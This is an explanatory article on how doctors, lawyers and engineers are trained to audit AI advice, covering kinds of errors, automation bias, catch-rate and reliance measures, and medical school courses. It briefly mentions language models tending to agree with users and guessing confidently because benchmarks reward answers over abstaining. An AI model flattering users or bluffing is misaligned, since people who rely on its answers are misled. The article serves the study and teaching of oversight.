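# Training professionals to audit AI advice in their own discipline

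## What does it mean for a professional to audit AI advice?

Auditing AI advice means judging whether a particular AI output is right and fit to act on. Doctors, lawyers and engineers increasingly do this in their ordinary work, because they use large language models (AI systems such as ChatGPT that write text in reply to a typed request) to suggest diagnoses, look for precedents and draft reports or plans. The doctor is still responsible for the treatment, the lawyer for the filing and the engineer for the sealed drawing, so someone has to notice when the AI's suggestion is wrong. Professional schools and employers have begun to teach people how to do this. What they need to teach depends a good deal on the kinds of errors the models make. These errors are usually called "hallucinations" (fabricated content that a model presents as fact), but they include other kinds of mistakes too.

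*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, a guide for patients and clinicians, describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department. The doctor's patient has unusual chest pain and slight changes on the electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity. The doctor types the symptoms into a general-purpose language model, which lists many possible causes but puts muscle pain and anxiety at the top. The doctor anchors on those and delays the blood test for heart damage while the patient is having a heart attack.

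The legal example is real. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research the reply and cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a decision that no court ever made. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) found that Schwartz had looked for the full text, failed to find it, and still put the case before the court. Schwartz thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

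*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), presents another hypothetical, this one for engineers. "Engineer A" uses AI tools to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and the plans for changes to the site's infrastructure. The engineer checks the report's key facts against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory look. The client then finds dimensions that do not line up and notices that the plans lack safety features that local regulations require.

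### Four kinds of error

In each story, a professional let through something that read well or looked finished, but the checks that would have stopped it are quite different from story to story and require different knowledge.

*Varghese* is a fabricated source. A reader can expose a fabricated source by looking it up in a database that the AI did not write and trying to open it. This takes very little expertise. Schwartz knew that free websites would display a reported decision if he typed in its citation, but he did not think a failed search could mean the case did not exist.

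A false fact is harder to check, because there may be no single place to look. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024 at 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinicians could ask OpenAI's GPT-4o for advice during the visit. In one case the model expanded "FGC" in a clinician's notes to "female genital circumcision", when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". Whoever wrote the note would catch that at once, but a colleague who did not know the abbreviation might miss it. The general check is to compare the statement with something independent of the AI, such as the scan or a standard reference, but the reader must know enough to suspect the statement first. Even a large group can miss an error. The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025)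 described how a research paper on Google's Med-Gemini models, with more than 50 authors, included a diagnosis involving the "basilar ganglia". No such structure exists; the term combines the basal ganglia, a region that helps control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. Google called it a misspelling, which it may have been, but a reader still needs to know anatomy to notice the error.

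An audit also has to catch false statements about real sources, and confirming that the source exists won't expose them. Avianca's lawyers reported that the few cited cases they could find did not support the points Schwartz had cited them for. Finding that kind of error requires reading the decision and understanding it.

Every line of an AI's advice may be correct even when the advice omits something important. GPT-4o's advice on a 28-year-old Kenyan woman with pain in the lower right abdomen left out a pregnancy test, and Engineer A's plans left out the safety features. Reading line by line does little to reveal such omissions, so the reviewer has to compare the advice with a separate list of what it should include. This can be a written list, such as a regulation or clinical guideline, or one that an experienced person could have written from memory before seeing the AI's version.

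The last kind of error is a sound rule wrongly applied. GPT-4o flagged a blood oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, but Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air is thinner and a cut-off suited to sea level flags healthy people. Agweyu and colleagues counted this among the hallucinations, but it needs a different remedy, because the cut-off is not invented and looking it up would not expose the error. The chest-pain case is similar. Common causes are more likely, but changes on the electrocardiogram are a reason to look beyond them. To catch this kind of error, the reviewer asks what the rule assumes and whether those assumptions hold for this patient or site. That requires understanding why the rule exists and knowing facts about the case that nobody may have typed into the prompt.

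The boundaries are rough, and one could also describe the chest-pain advice as omitting urgency. But checking does seem to get much harder from one end to the other. A careful clerk could have caught *Varghese*, whereas catching the oxygen mistake takes someone who could have done the consultation unaided.

So it matters which errors are common, and the best-known ones may not be the most important. In the Kenyan sample, the panel found hallucinations in 50 responses and potentially harmful recommendations in 115, so at least 65 of the potentially harmful responses contained no hallucination that the panel identified. Inappropriate medication and missing diagnoses made up most of the potential harm. These are expert judgements, and some are less certain than others. A single evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 concerns rated as major, and a later audit found that many of the 37 were judgement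 calls. Even so, a clinician trained to look only for made-up content would have missed a good deal of bad advice.

### Why fluent text can be wrong

A language model first learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. It reproduces spelling and the format of legal citations well because they follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that this kind of training leads to some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage. Further training could teach it to say when it doesn't know. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know",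 so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A well-organised memo with correctly formatted citations is some evidence of care when a junior colleague wrote it, because polish takes a person effort, but it is much weaker evidence when a model did. *Varghese* came with a docket number and a panel of named judges, all of them real people, yet it failed a close reading. Castel noted that it opens with a wrongful-death claim and then turns into the story of a different man whom an airline had refused to board. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing that cited *Varghese*, had checked the filing for flow and grammar, where a language model is least likely to make mistakes, and had not looked at any of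 the authorities it cited.

### Auditing one output and auditing a system

People also use "audit" to mean evaluating an AI system as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats the two kinds of audit as separate layers of human oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or overrides a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, someone reviews many outputs, so a designer might notice that a model has become less accurate over time and retrain it. The paper adds a compliance layer, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems once the rules for such systems take effect, and an organisation will probably need more than one of these layers to provide it.

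The Kenyan study contains both activities. The physicians on the panel were auditing a system, with scoring criteria, a half-day of training and no patient waiting. The clinician who had pressed the "AI Consult" button was auditing advice, with the patient in the room. Neither kind of audit can replace the other. A clinician who knows that about 8% of a system's responses contain harmful recommendations knows how wary to be in general, but not whether the response on the screen is one of them. Training professionals to audit AI advice concerns how they judge that individual response.

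### Automation bias

Schwartz had evidence against *Varghese* and explained it away. Psychologists would call this automation bias, which means giving an automated recommendation more weight than it deserves. It can lead to commission errors, where people follow wrong advice, sometimes despite contrary information, and omission errors, where they miss something because the system did not flag it. For example, a plant operator who relies on the alarm and stops reading the gauges will overlook a fault that doesn't set it off.

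The concept of automation bias is much older than language models. It comes from research on how pilots work with cockpit automation and how operators supervise industrial processes, and it later spread to medicine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and linked automation bias to complacency, in which people doing several tasks at once stop watching the automated one closely. The review treats attention as central to both problems. When an aid is usually right, its users tend to pay less attention to it and so miss its occasional errors.

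Their review is discouraging for anyone planning a course. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, that it can affect teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, partly supports this. In it, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed written cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained errors planted by the researchers diagnosed less accurately than those with unaltered advice. The course did not fully protect them, but the trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped somewhat. The evidence here therefore gives little support to the stronger claim that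 training does not even reduce automation bias.

Language models may make the problem worse. A cockpit warning is a light or a tone, whereas a language model supplies a paragraph of confident reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language strengthens the bias, but notes that the studies it covers had not tested this directly. Unlike a silent alarm, a page of advice also looks complete, which probably makes omissions easier to miss. According to another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. If that holds generally, deference will be greatest for the misapplied rule and the missing item, which are already the hardest errors to check for.

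### Why blanket distrust also does harm

Auditing AI advice means recognizing correct suggestions as well as errors. A reviewer who rejected every AI output would catch every error but would also lose every correct suggestion, and some of those matter. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital doctors, describes a scenario in which a patient has unexplained breathing trouble. A language model suggests lung damage from the cancer drug paclitaxel, which the doctor had not considered. The doctor consults the lung specialists and starts treatment, and the patient recovers quickly.

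The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means avoiding both overreliance (accepting wrong AI advice) and underreliance (rejecting right advice). The two problems can occur together, as they did in the Kenyan clinics. Agweyu and colleagues judged that clinicians wholly or partly adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations and acted on only 22% of the beneficial ones. In 362 consultations, the clinician carried on with a risky plan although GPT-4o had offered helpful guidance.

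The 58% may overstate how often the AI misled clinicians. In many of the worst cases, the model had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so a clinician who left the notes unchanged would appear to have followed the AI. But this also suggests that advice is easier to accept when it agrees with a plan than when it disrupts it, whether or not the advice is right. More trust in the AI overall would lead clinicians to accept more bad advice, while less trust would lead them to ignore more good advice. They needed to judge each piece of advice on its merits.

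Distrusting AI advice also takes up time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### The expertise that checking needs

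Faas and colleagues use Sterz and colleagues' list of what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job well. Schwartz had the power, since he could have dropped the citation. His motivation is in doubt, because Castel found that he had acted in bad faith. Whatever his motivation, he knew too little to have written the answer he was checking, because he had always practised in state courts and the question involved an aviation treaty and federal bankruptcy law.

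Engineer A did have the expertise, and the plans still went out with errors. The ethics board put weight on the recent retirement of Engineer B, a senior colleague who used to review Engineer A's drafts. The board also pointed to the society's definition of "responsible charge", the standard an engineer must meet before sealing a document. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them, without having been involved in the design, does not meet that standard, which suggests that a person who only reviews work is poorly placed to check it.

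That standard is demanding, and AI makes it harder to meet because experts are moving from doing tasks themselves to overseeing output. Checking that output takes expertise, which comes largely from practice, and AI changes how much practice people get. They need not lose expertise as a result. The framework that describes the paclitaxel case recommends that doctors who missed a diagnosis the model suggested ask themselves why they missed it, which would turn each consultation into a small exercise. This works only if doctors form a view before reading the model's answer, and a tool that instantly produces a finished draft gives a busy doctor little reason to do so.

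## How well do professionals catch AI errors?

Tests of professionals have produced very different results. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a small 2021 pilot, had 50 general practitioners (GPs) assess skin lesions online with help from a fictitious AI tool. When the tool's diagnosis was wrong, only 10% correctly disagreed with it. By contrast, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Take the Wheel* that experienced players in a quiz tournament who had the right answer switched to an AI's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time.

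Expertise probably explains some of this gap. The GPs who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting the wrong advice, and the quiz players were playing a game they had practised for years. But the percentages also measure different things. The GPs' figure covers everyone who received wrong advice, including people who could not have diagnosed the lesion alone, whereas the players' figure covers only questions they had already answered correctly, including those on which the AI agreed with them.

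### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

The catch rate, H, is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer flags as wrong. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong. H means little without F, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both in a study of EduPanel, an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan, all with teaching experience, first scored 12 videos on ten such qualities by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each score, again from 1 to 5. The researchers told them that "the assistant can be wrong", but not that some of the scores were planted errors, each at least two points from the AI's original score.

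If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than too harsh (40%), and more big errors than small ones. Even when the planted score was off by four points, the maximum on a five-point scale, they flagged only 55%.

When most AI outputs are correct, a reviewer can look quite accurate overall while missing more than half of the errors. Of the 106 AI scores in the comparison, 26 were planted errors, so a reviewer who approved everything would have been right about 75% of the time. The experts' overall accuracy works out at about 79%.

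### Separating skill from suspicion

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, or by becoming more suspicious of all outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to distinguish the two. The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags any output whose impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups are for that reviewer, and response bias is where the reviewer sets the threshold.

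The usual formulas need only H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is response bias. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. For the EduPanel experts, z(0.44) is about −0.15 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d′ is about 1.13 and c is about 0.72.

A reviewer with a d′ of zero cannot tell planted errors from correct scores, and one who catches 84% of errors with 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. The experts therefore had real but modest skill. A reviewer with a c of zero has equal miss and false-alarm rates. The experts' c is well above zero, meaning they were inclined to accept scores as correct.

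These values assume two bell curves of equal width, and they pool 12 people who presumably differed. Another figure from Dong and colleagues allows a rough check. They found that a planted error received lower agreement than a correct score 77% of the time. With a d′ of 1.13, the model predicts about 79%, so it fits reasonably well.

The distinction matters for judging whether training works. Suppose a course did nothing for these experts' sensitivity but made them suspicious enough to bring c down to zero. Their catch rate would rise from 44% to about 71%, and their false-alarm rate from 10% to about 29%. A before-and-after comparison of catch rates alone would make the course look very successful.

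A positive c is not a fault in itself, because whether more suspicion would be better depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the Kenyan clinics, about 8% of the AI's responses contained harmful recommendations. If the EduPanel rates applied to 1,000 such responses, the reviewer would catch 35 of the 80 harmful ones and wrongly flag 92 others. The more suspicious reviewer would catch 57 and wrongly flag about 263. The extra false alarms may be well worth it if each takes a minute to check in a reference book and a miss leads to a patient's death, but a busy clinic might stop taking the flags seriously.

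### Noticing an error and acting on it

The EduPanel experts could revise their own scores after seeing the AI's, but they usually left them unchanged. They changed 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a bad output without changing their own rating.

This is less worrying than it sounds, because an expert whose own score was already right had no reason to change it. When the experts did revise a score next to a planted error, only 17% of the revisions moved towards the planted score and away from the correct one. But the experts had their own scores to fall back on. A lawyer checking an AI's draft usually has no version of their own, so any error they don't correct stays in. Steven Schwartz, for example, could not find *Varghese* but cited it anyway. A test that counts private doubts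 as catches will therefore overstate how many errors a reviewer would stop.

### Changing one's mind for the right reasons

H and F suit a task where the reviewer's only job is to approve or flag. Often, though, the professional also has an opinion about the answer, and agreeing with correct advice proves little if they would have said the same thing without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. They leave out cases where the first decision already matches the advice, since nobody can tell from those whom the person was relying on. That leaves two ratios, each running from 0 to 1:

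- **Relative AI reliance:** when the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, how often does the person switch to the right answer?
- **Relative self-reliance:** when the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, how often does the person keep the right answer?

The two ratios can change independently. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people recruited online judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 0.30 to 0.39, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same (0.72 and 0.69). If the highlighting had only made people trust the AI more, relative self-reliance should have clearly fallen.

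The best data on professionals come from Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In 2023, they showed 24 images of skin lesions to 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years of experience on average. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a scale from benign to malignant, saw an AI's opinion and could then change their rating. The AI was simulated, and the researchers made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images. They told the dermatologists that it was about 80% accurate.

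*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyses these data alongside a similar experiment in which non-experts classified art images. The advice in that experiment was also wrong on 5 of 24 images.

| | Dermatologists, skin lesions | Non-experts, art |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 223 | 244 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.100 | 0.306 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.851 | 0.666 |
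| Accuracy before wrong advice | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | 43.9% | 34.0% |
| Change | −7.1 points | −17.2 points |

The two studies can't show that expertise more than halves the damage from bad advice, because they differ in both task and people, and neither the dermatologists nor the art participants did the other group's task. Liu treats the gap between their results as purely descriptive.

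The dermatologists' 0.851 looks more like a habit of keeping their first answer than detection of bad advice, because they kept it about equally often whether or not they should have. According to the counts Küper and colleagues published, when the dermatologists started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). When they started out wrong and the AI was right, they stayed wrong in 1,245 of 1,384 cases (90%). The art participants were more willing to switch but not obviously more discerning. On average, they switched to right advice 31% of the time and abandoned a right answer 33% of the time.

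The scoring makes this look somewhat worse than it was. An answer near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who drifted to "unsure" could only lose correct answers. A finer measure of how far the dermatologists moved towards the advice showed that they responded slightly more to correct advice than to incorrect advice.

The ratios also exclude the many cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake. The dermatologists received wrong advice 1,115 times. They had already made a mistake in 546 of those cases, and they ended up right in three of the 546. In the worst cases in the Kenyan clinics, the model's output often supported a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A high relative self-reliance score doesn't protect against these errors, because the professional has no correct initial answer to keep.

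Underreliance reduced these dermatologists' accuracy more than overreliance did, so training them only to resist AI advice would address the smaller problem. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%. Accepting all of its advice would have given them 79%. However, the researchers chose the AI's accuracy, so this result doesn't justify deferring to a real tool.

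### Testing what happens when the AI gets worse

The reanalysis is part of what Liu calls a resilience stress test, which involves measuring how well people do with the AI's normal advice, making the advice worse in a controlled way, and then measuring how much their performance drops and whether it recovers. The first measurement matters. In a trip-planning experiment with 258 people, final accuracy under misleading advice ranged from 21% to 72% across conditions, but most of that variation was there before anyone saw the advice, because some tasks were harder.

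In the clearest demonstration, participants chose 30 chess moves with an AI's help, and for one group the AI's quality dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth. That group's share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials, then rose to 33% over the last five. Their unaided first choices did not show the same drop, so tiredness or harder positions are unlikely to explain it. They seem to have kept trusting the AI because its earlier advice had been good. Professionals could respond in much the same way when a familiar tool gets a bad update, although ten trials are too few to tell how long the habit would last.

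Liu also reanalyzed a logical-reasoning experiment with 249 people recruited online. A tutorial helped participants who had misjudged their own performance to judge it better, cutting the average error in their self-assessments from 1.67 to 1.14. It did not detectably improve accuracy when the AI's advice was misleading. The estimated change was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.9 to +6.0. Better self-assessment is useful, but it isn't evidence that a course's students catch more errors.

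### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

The dermatologists had only an image to go on. In ordinary practice a doctor sometimes also learns what happened to the patient, and one might hope that this would expose a bad AI system over time. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in the journal PLOS Digital Health in July 2026, tested this with 223 physicians. (They are a different group from the 223 dermatologists.)

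Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically to the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

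In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked equally well in both groups. 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 for each group. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and rated its effectiveness for them at 69.5, which was much too high. They gave it to 56% of the patients with the discouraging label and rated it at 51, which was about right.

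In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. Vinas and colleagues found that the physicians treated 78% of the patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups. The physicians continued to believe that the AI's labels were meaningful and that the drug worked.

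Part of the explanation may be that the physicians' own choices shaped what they saw. Someone who treats 78% of a group has only six or seven untreated patients for comparison, and seeing treated patients steadily get better feels like success. But this can't fully explain the result, because the average physician in the "less sensitive" group treated about 11 patients, left 19 untreated and could have noticed that both did equally well.

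The physicians' deference to the AI is defensible, since they knew nothing about the disease or how the AI worked, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a good reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. But deference is easier to defend in the treatment decisions than in the ratings of the drug's effectiveness, which the physicians gave just after seeing 60 outcomes. It is also unclear how much the AI itself contributed to the mistakes, because the study did not include groups that saw a human expert's labels or went without labels. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier study that did not present the labels as an AI's work, so the problem may lie in how people learn from labels generally.

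After seeing all the outcomes in the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly predicted how strongly the labels affected their prescribing. A survey asking doctors whether they trust AI would probably not have identified the ones the AI was misleading.

### What laboratory tests miss

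All of these experiments are artificial, and the resulting biases do not all point the same way.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that the experts could check from the video itself, which is fair test design but removes the hardest errors. One video contained a natural mistake, placing DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and the AI caught the mistake. Küper and colleagues chose at random which images the AI would get wrong. A real system probably fails more often on images that people also find hard, which would produce more of the shared mistakes that the dermatologists almost never corrected.

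Errors are also far more common in tests than they should be in practice. About a fifth of the advice the dermatologists received was wrong, and in the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments the AI's classification was worthless throughout. Researchers include so many errors because a test with one error in 200 outputs would need an enormous number of outputs to measure catch rates. But catch rates could be lower in ordinary work than in the laboratory, because people may watch less closely when errors are rare, and participants who have just read that the assistant can be wrong are likely to be unusually alert.

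Misjudging a written case harms no patient and gets nobody sued, so participants may check AI advice more or less carefully than they would in practice. *Do as AI say*, an earlier study of physicians' responses to diagnostic advice, acknowledges that its web-based test could capture the risk in a decision only to a limited extent, and that doctors might behave differently with a deployed system. They might check more carefully with a real patient in front of them, or less carefully with a full waiting room and no researcher asking how much they agree with each line. The trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan also used written cases and planted errors, so it shares these limits.

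The quiz tournament avoided several of these problems. Gor and colleagues gave 23 experienced players AI teammates that made natural mistakes, in matches the players wanted to win. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs and then gave a final answer. The teams' accuracy rose from 43% to 82%. They rarely abandoned a correct answer, and by the researchers' count they missed only 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one.

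This is the most encouraging result here, but it may not carry over to professional work. Good quiz players can often recognise a correct answer on sight, whereas a lawyer has to read a case to tell whether an interpretation of it is correct. The players could also discuss answers with their teammates. Even so, they did much worse when an AI shared their mistake. When one of the two AIs repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time.

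The players' AI teammates ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, and the dermatologists' AI was not a real model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes that were easiest to catch have probably disappeared first. If so, a catch rate measured on an older model is probably higher than the rate for a newer one.

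## What are clinicians taught, and does it help?

Most US medical schools now teach something about AI, but few courses seem to spend much time on how to check a particular answer. Teachers who have evaluated these courses have mostly asked students what they thought of them or how confident they felt afterwards. No published trial appears to have tested whether clinicians who took a course catch more AI errors than those who did not.

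### How common is the teaching?

According to the Association of American Medical Colleges' survey report *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025), 88 of the 166 schools that responded in 2023 (53%) had AI somewhere in the curriculum. A year later, 140 of 182 did (77%), and 107 of those made at least some of it compulsory. Basic concepts and ethics were the most common compulsory topics, at roughly 60 schools each. The report's list of six topics does not include checking an AI's output, though some schools may cover it under "AI in care delivery".

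A school can also report offering AI teaching that hardly any of its students receive. *Novel Blended Learning on Artificial Intelligence for Medical Students* (Oftring, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) cites two German surveys from about the same time. In one, 72% of medical schools reported offering some teaching on AI, while in the other, 70% of medical students reported never having had any education in digital topics. Most of the courses were electives or extracurricular, which probably explains the gap. *AI Integration in Spanish Undergraduate Medical Education* found no explicit AI content in the medical curricula of 36 of 52 universities.

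Even courses on AI give little attention to checking its output. Feigerlova (2026), in *How to Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Medical Education*, reports that students rarely learn to compare AI output with clinical guidelines or the primary literature. *Development of AI competencies within the medical curriculum*, another review, found that most studies emphasised foundational knowledge, such as how machine learning works. That knowledge is useful, but a doctor who understands how a language model produces text may still not notice that it has recommended the wrong drug.

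There is also little evidence on whether this teaching works. Few of the 36 papers covered in *Artificial Intelligence Integration in U.S. Healthcare Professional Degree Programs* evaluated teaching with objective measures taken before and after it. Most were surveys or reviews of other papers.

### A half-hour workshop at the Mayo Clinic

One of the few published courses that focus on checking an AI's answer is for internal medicine residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) at the Mayo Clinic. The course, described in *Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026), replaced one of the residents' four 30-minute journal clubs, where they practise appraising published research.

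The facilitator spends the first two minutes on why the subject matters and reminds residents not to enter anything that could identify a patient. The next eight minutes cover how language models go wrong, including their tendency to agree with the user, and how to write a prompt that asks for a comparison of alternatives and a statement of uncertainty. Residents then have ten minutes to put a fictional patient's problem to whichever model they like and compare the answers in groups of two or three. The answers often differ, and in a short debrief the facilitator uses this to argue that doctors need a better way to judge them. The facilitator then spends eight minutes introducing three checks: internal validation, external verification and contextual application. The last two minutes cover how to match the amount of checking to the risk. A draft leaflet for patients may only need editing,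 but a treatment recommendation needs verification before anyone acts on it.

An invented case shows how the checks work. A 67-year-old woman asks whether she should start taking low-dose aspirin daily. She has high blood pressure but no recorded heart disease. The resident asks a language model, which recommends aspirin because it lowers the risk of a heart attack.

**Internal validation** tests whether the answer is consistent. The resident rephrases the question and asks the model how sure it is. This time the answer is that the risk of bleeding usually outweighs the benefit at the patient's age. The resident knows that at least one of the answers is wrong for this patient, but not which one.

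**External verification** compares the answer with a trusted source. The resident finds 2022 guidance from the US Preventive Services Task Force, a national expert panel, advising people aged 60 or over against starting aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. So the second answer seems right.

**Contextual application** means checking whether the verified information fits this patient. The resident takes a fuller history and learns that the patient had a stent put in a coronary artery at a hospital abroad four years ago. The guidance covers people without known heart disease, so it does not apply to her, and aspirin or a similar drug is probably appropriate after all.

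The three checks suit different kinds of error. Repeating the question works well when the model is guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays in three attempts. It helps much less when the model makes the same mistake every time. If GPT-4o consistently applied a sea-level oxygen cut-off to patients in Nairobi, asking again would only make the wrong answer look more reliable. Looking things up exposes invented sources and outdated advice. Catching the Nairobi mistake would probably require the third check, which depends most on what the doctor already knows.

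None of the three directly covers what the AI's answer has left out. Feigerlova's checklist for students, VERIFY, includes this check as its "I", which stands for "Incomplete?" A resident who reads a whole guideline during external verification might still notice an omission, but one who only looks up the claims in the answer probably would not.

The workshop also leaves little time to practice the checks, because residents work on their case before they learn them. Stephenson and colleagues chose this order so that residents would see how much the answers vary, and they suggest extending the session to 45 or 60 minutes where possible. Good teaching cases may become harder to find. During the course, the team noticed that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, seemed to give more consistent answers that followed guidelines more closely. They now recommend cases where the benefits and risks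 are finely balanced, since these still produce varied answers.

### Longer exercises in Virginia and Mainz

At the University of Virginia, students critique an AI's answers in their first month of medical school. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine* (Worden, Cruise and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. A geneticist gave ChatGPT ten prompts, each describing a patient with a suspected genetic disease and asking four clinical questions. Each of the 155 students received one of the responses and had two weeks to write 300 to 500 words on its accuracy, clarity and completeness, citing four or five sources from the biomedical literature. They then met in groups of nine with a genetic counsellor. The three students in each group who had worked on the same response compared their critiques and explained the disease together, as if to the patient's family.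 A librarian later commented on each student's sources.

The curriculum had not yet covered any of these diseases, so the first-year students had to look things up. By contrast, the final-year students who judged GPT-3.5's answers in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025) could draw on years of earlier teaching. Many of the first-year students seem to have found real weaknesses. They wrote that ChatGPT gave a useful summary for a layperson but left out details that matter for diagnosis and management. This is encouraging because omissions are among the harder errors to notice.

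But nobody reported how many errors the students found. Because the ten responses were fixed, the geneticist could have listed the mistakes in each one and compared the list with the 15 or so critiques of it. The published evaluation contains only a general account of the essays and some comments from students. The teachers also did not hand out correct answers, so a student who missed a serious mistake might not have found out until a later course covered the disease. And two weeks is far longer than a doctor has to check an answer in a clinic.

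Oftring and colleagues describe a longer course at the University Medical Centre in Mainz, Germany. It is a five-day elective on digital medicine for students in their clinical years, and its AI module takes 20 hours, including preparatory reading, a day of workshops and a group project. In one workshop, a lecturer plays a patient. One student takes a history in the usual way and suggests a diagnosis. A second student then interviews the lecturer by reading out questions from Ada, a symptom-checking app. The class compares the diagnoses and discusses which questions the student and the app each missed.

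This is a good exercise in auditing advice, because the first student commits to a diagnosis before anyone sees the app's, and comparing the two can expose omissions in both. Other parts of the module are closer to demonstrations. For example, a radiologist shows software that finds possible tumours in lung scans, and a pathologist shows how AI can help detect malignant changes in tissue.

Oftring and colleagues evaluated the course by interviewing all 35 students from three runs of it. All 35 would recommend it, and the paper concludes that the module "effectively generates competences regarding AI technology". Interviews cannot really establish that. They can usefully show that students talk thoughtfully about AI, but a student who speaks well about its limits may still accept a wrong diagnosis from an app.

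### Why more confidence could do harm

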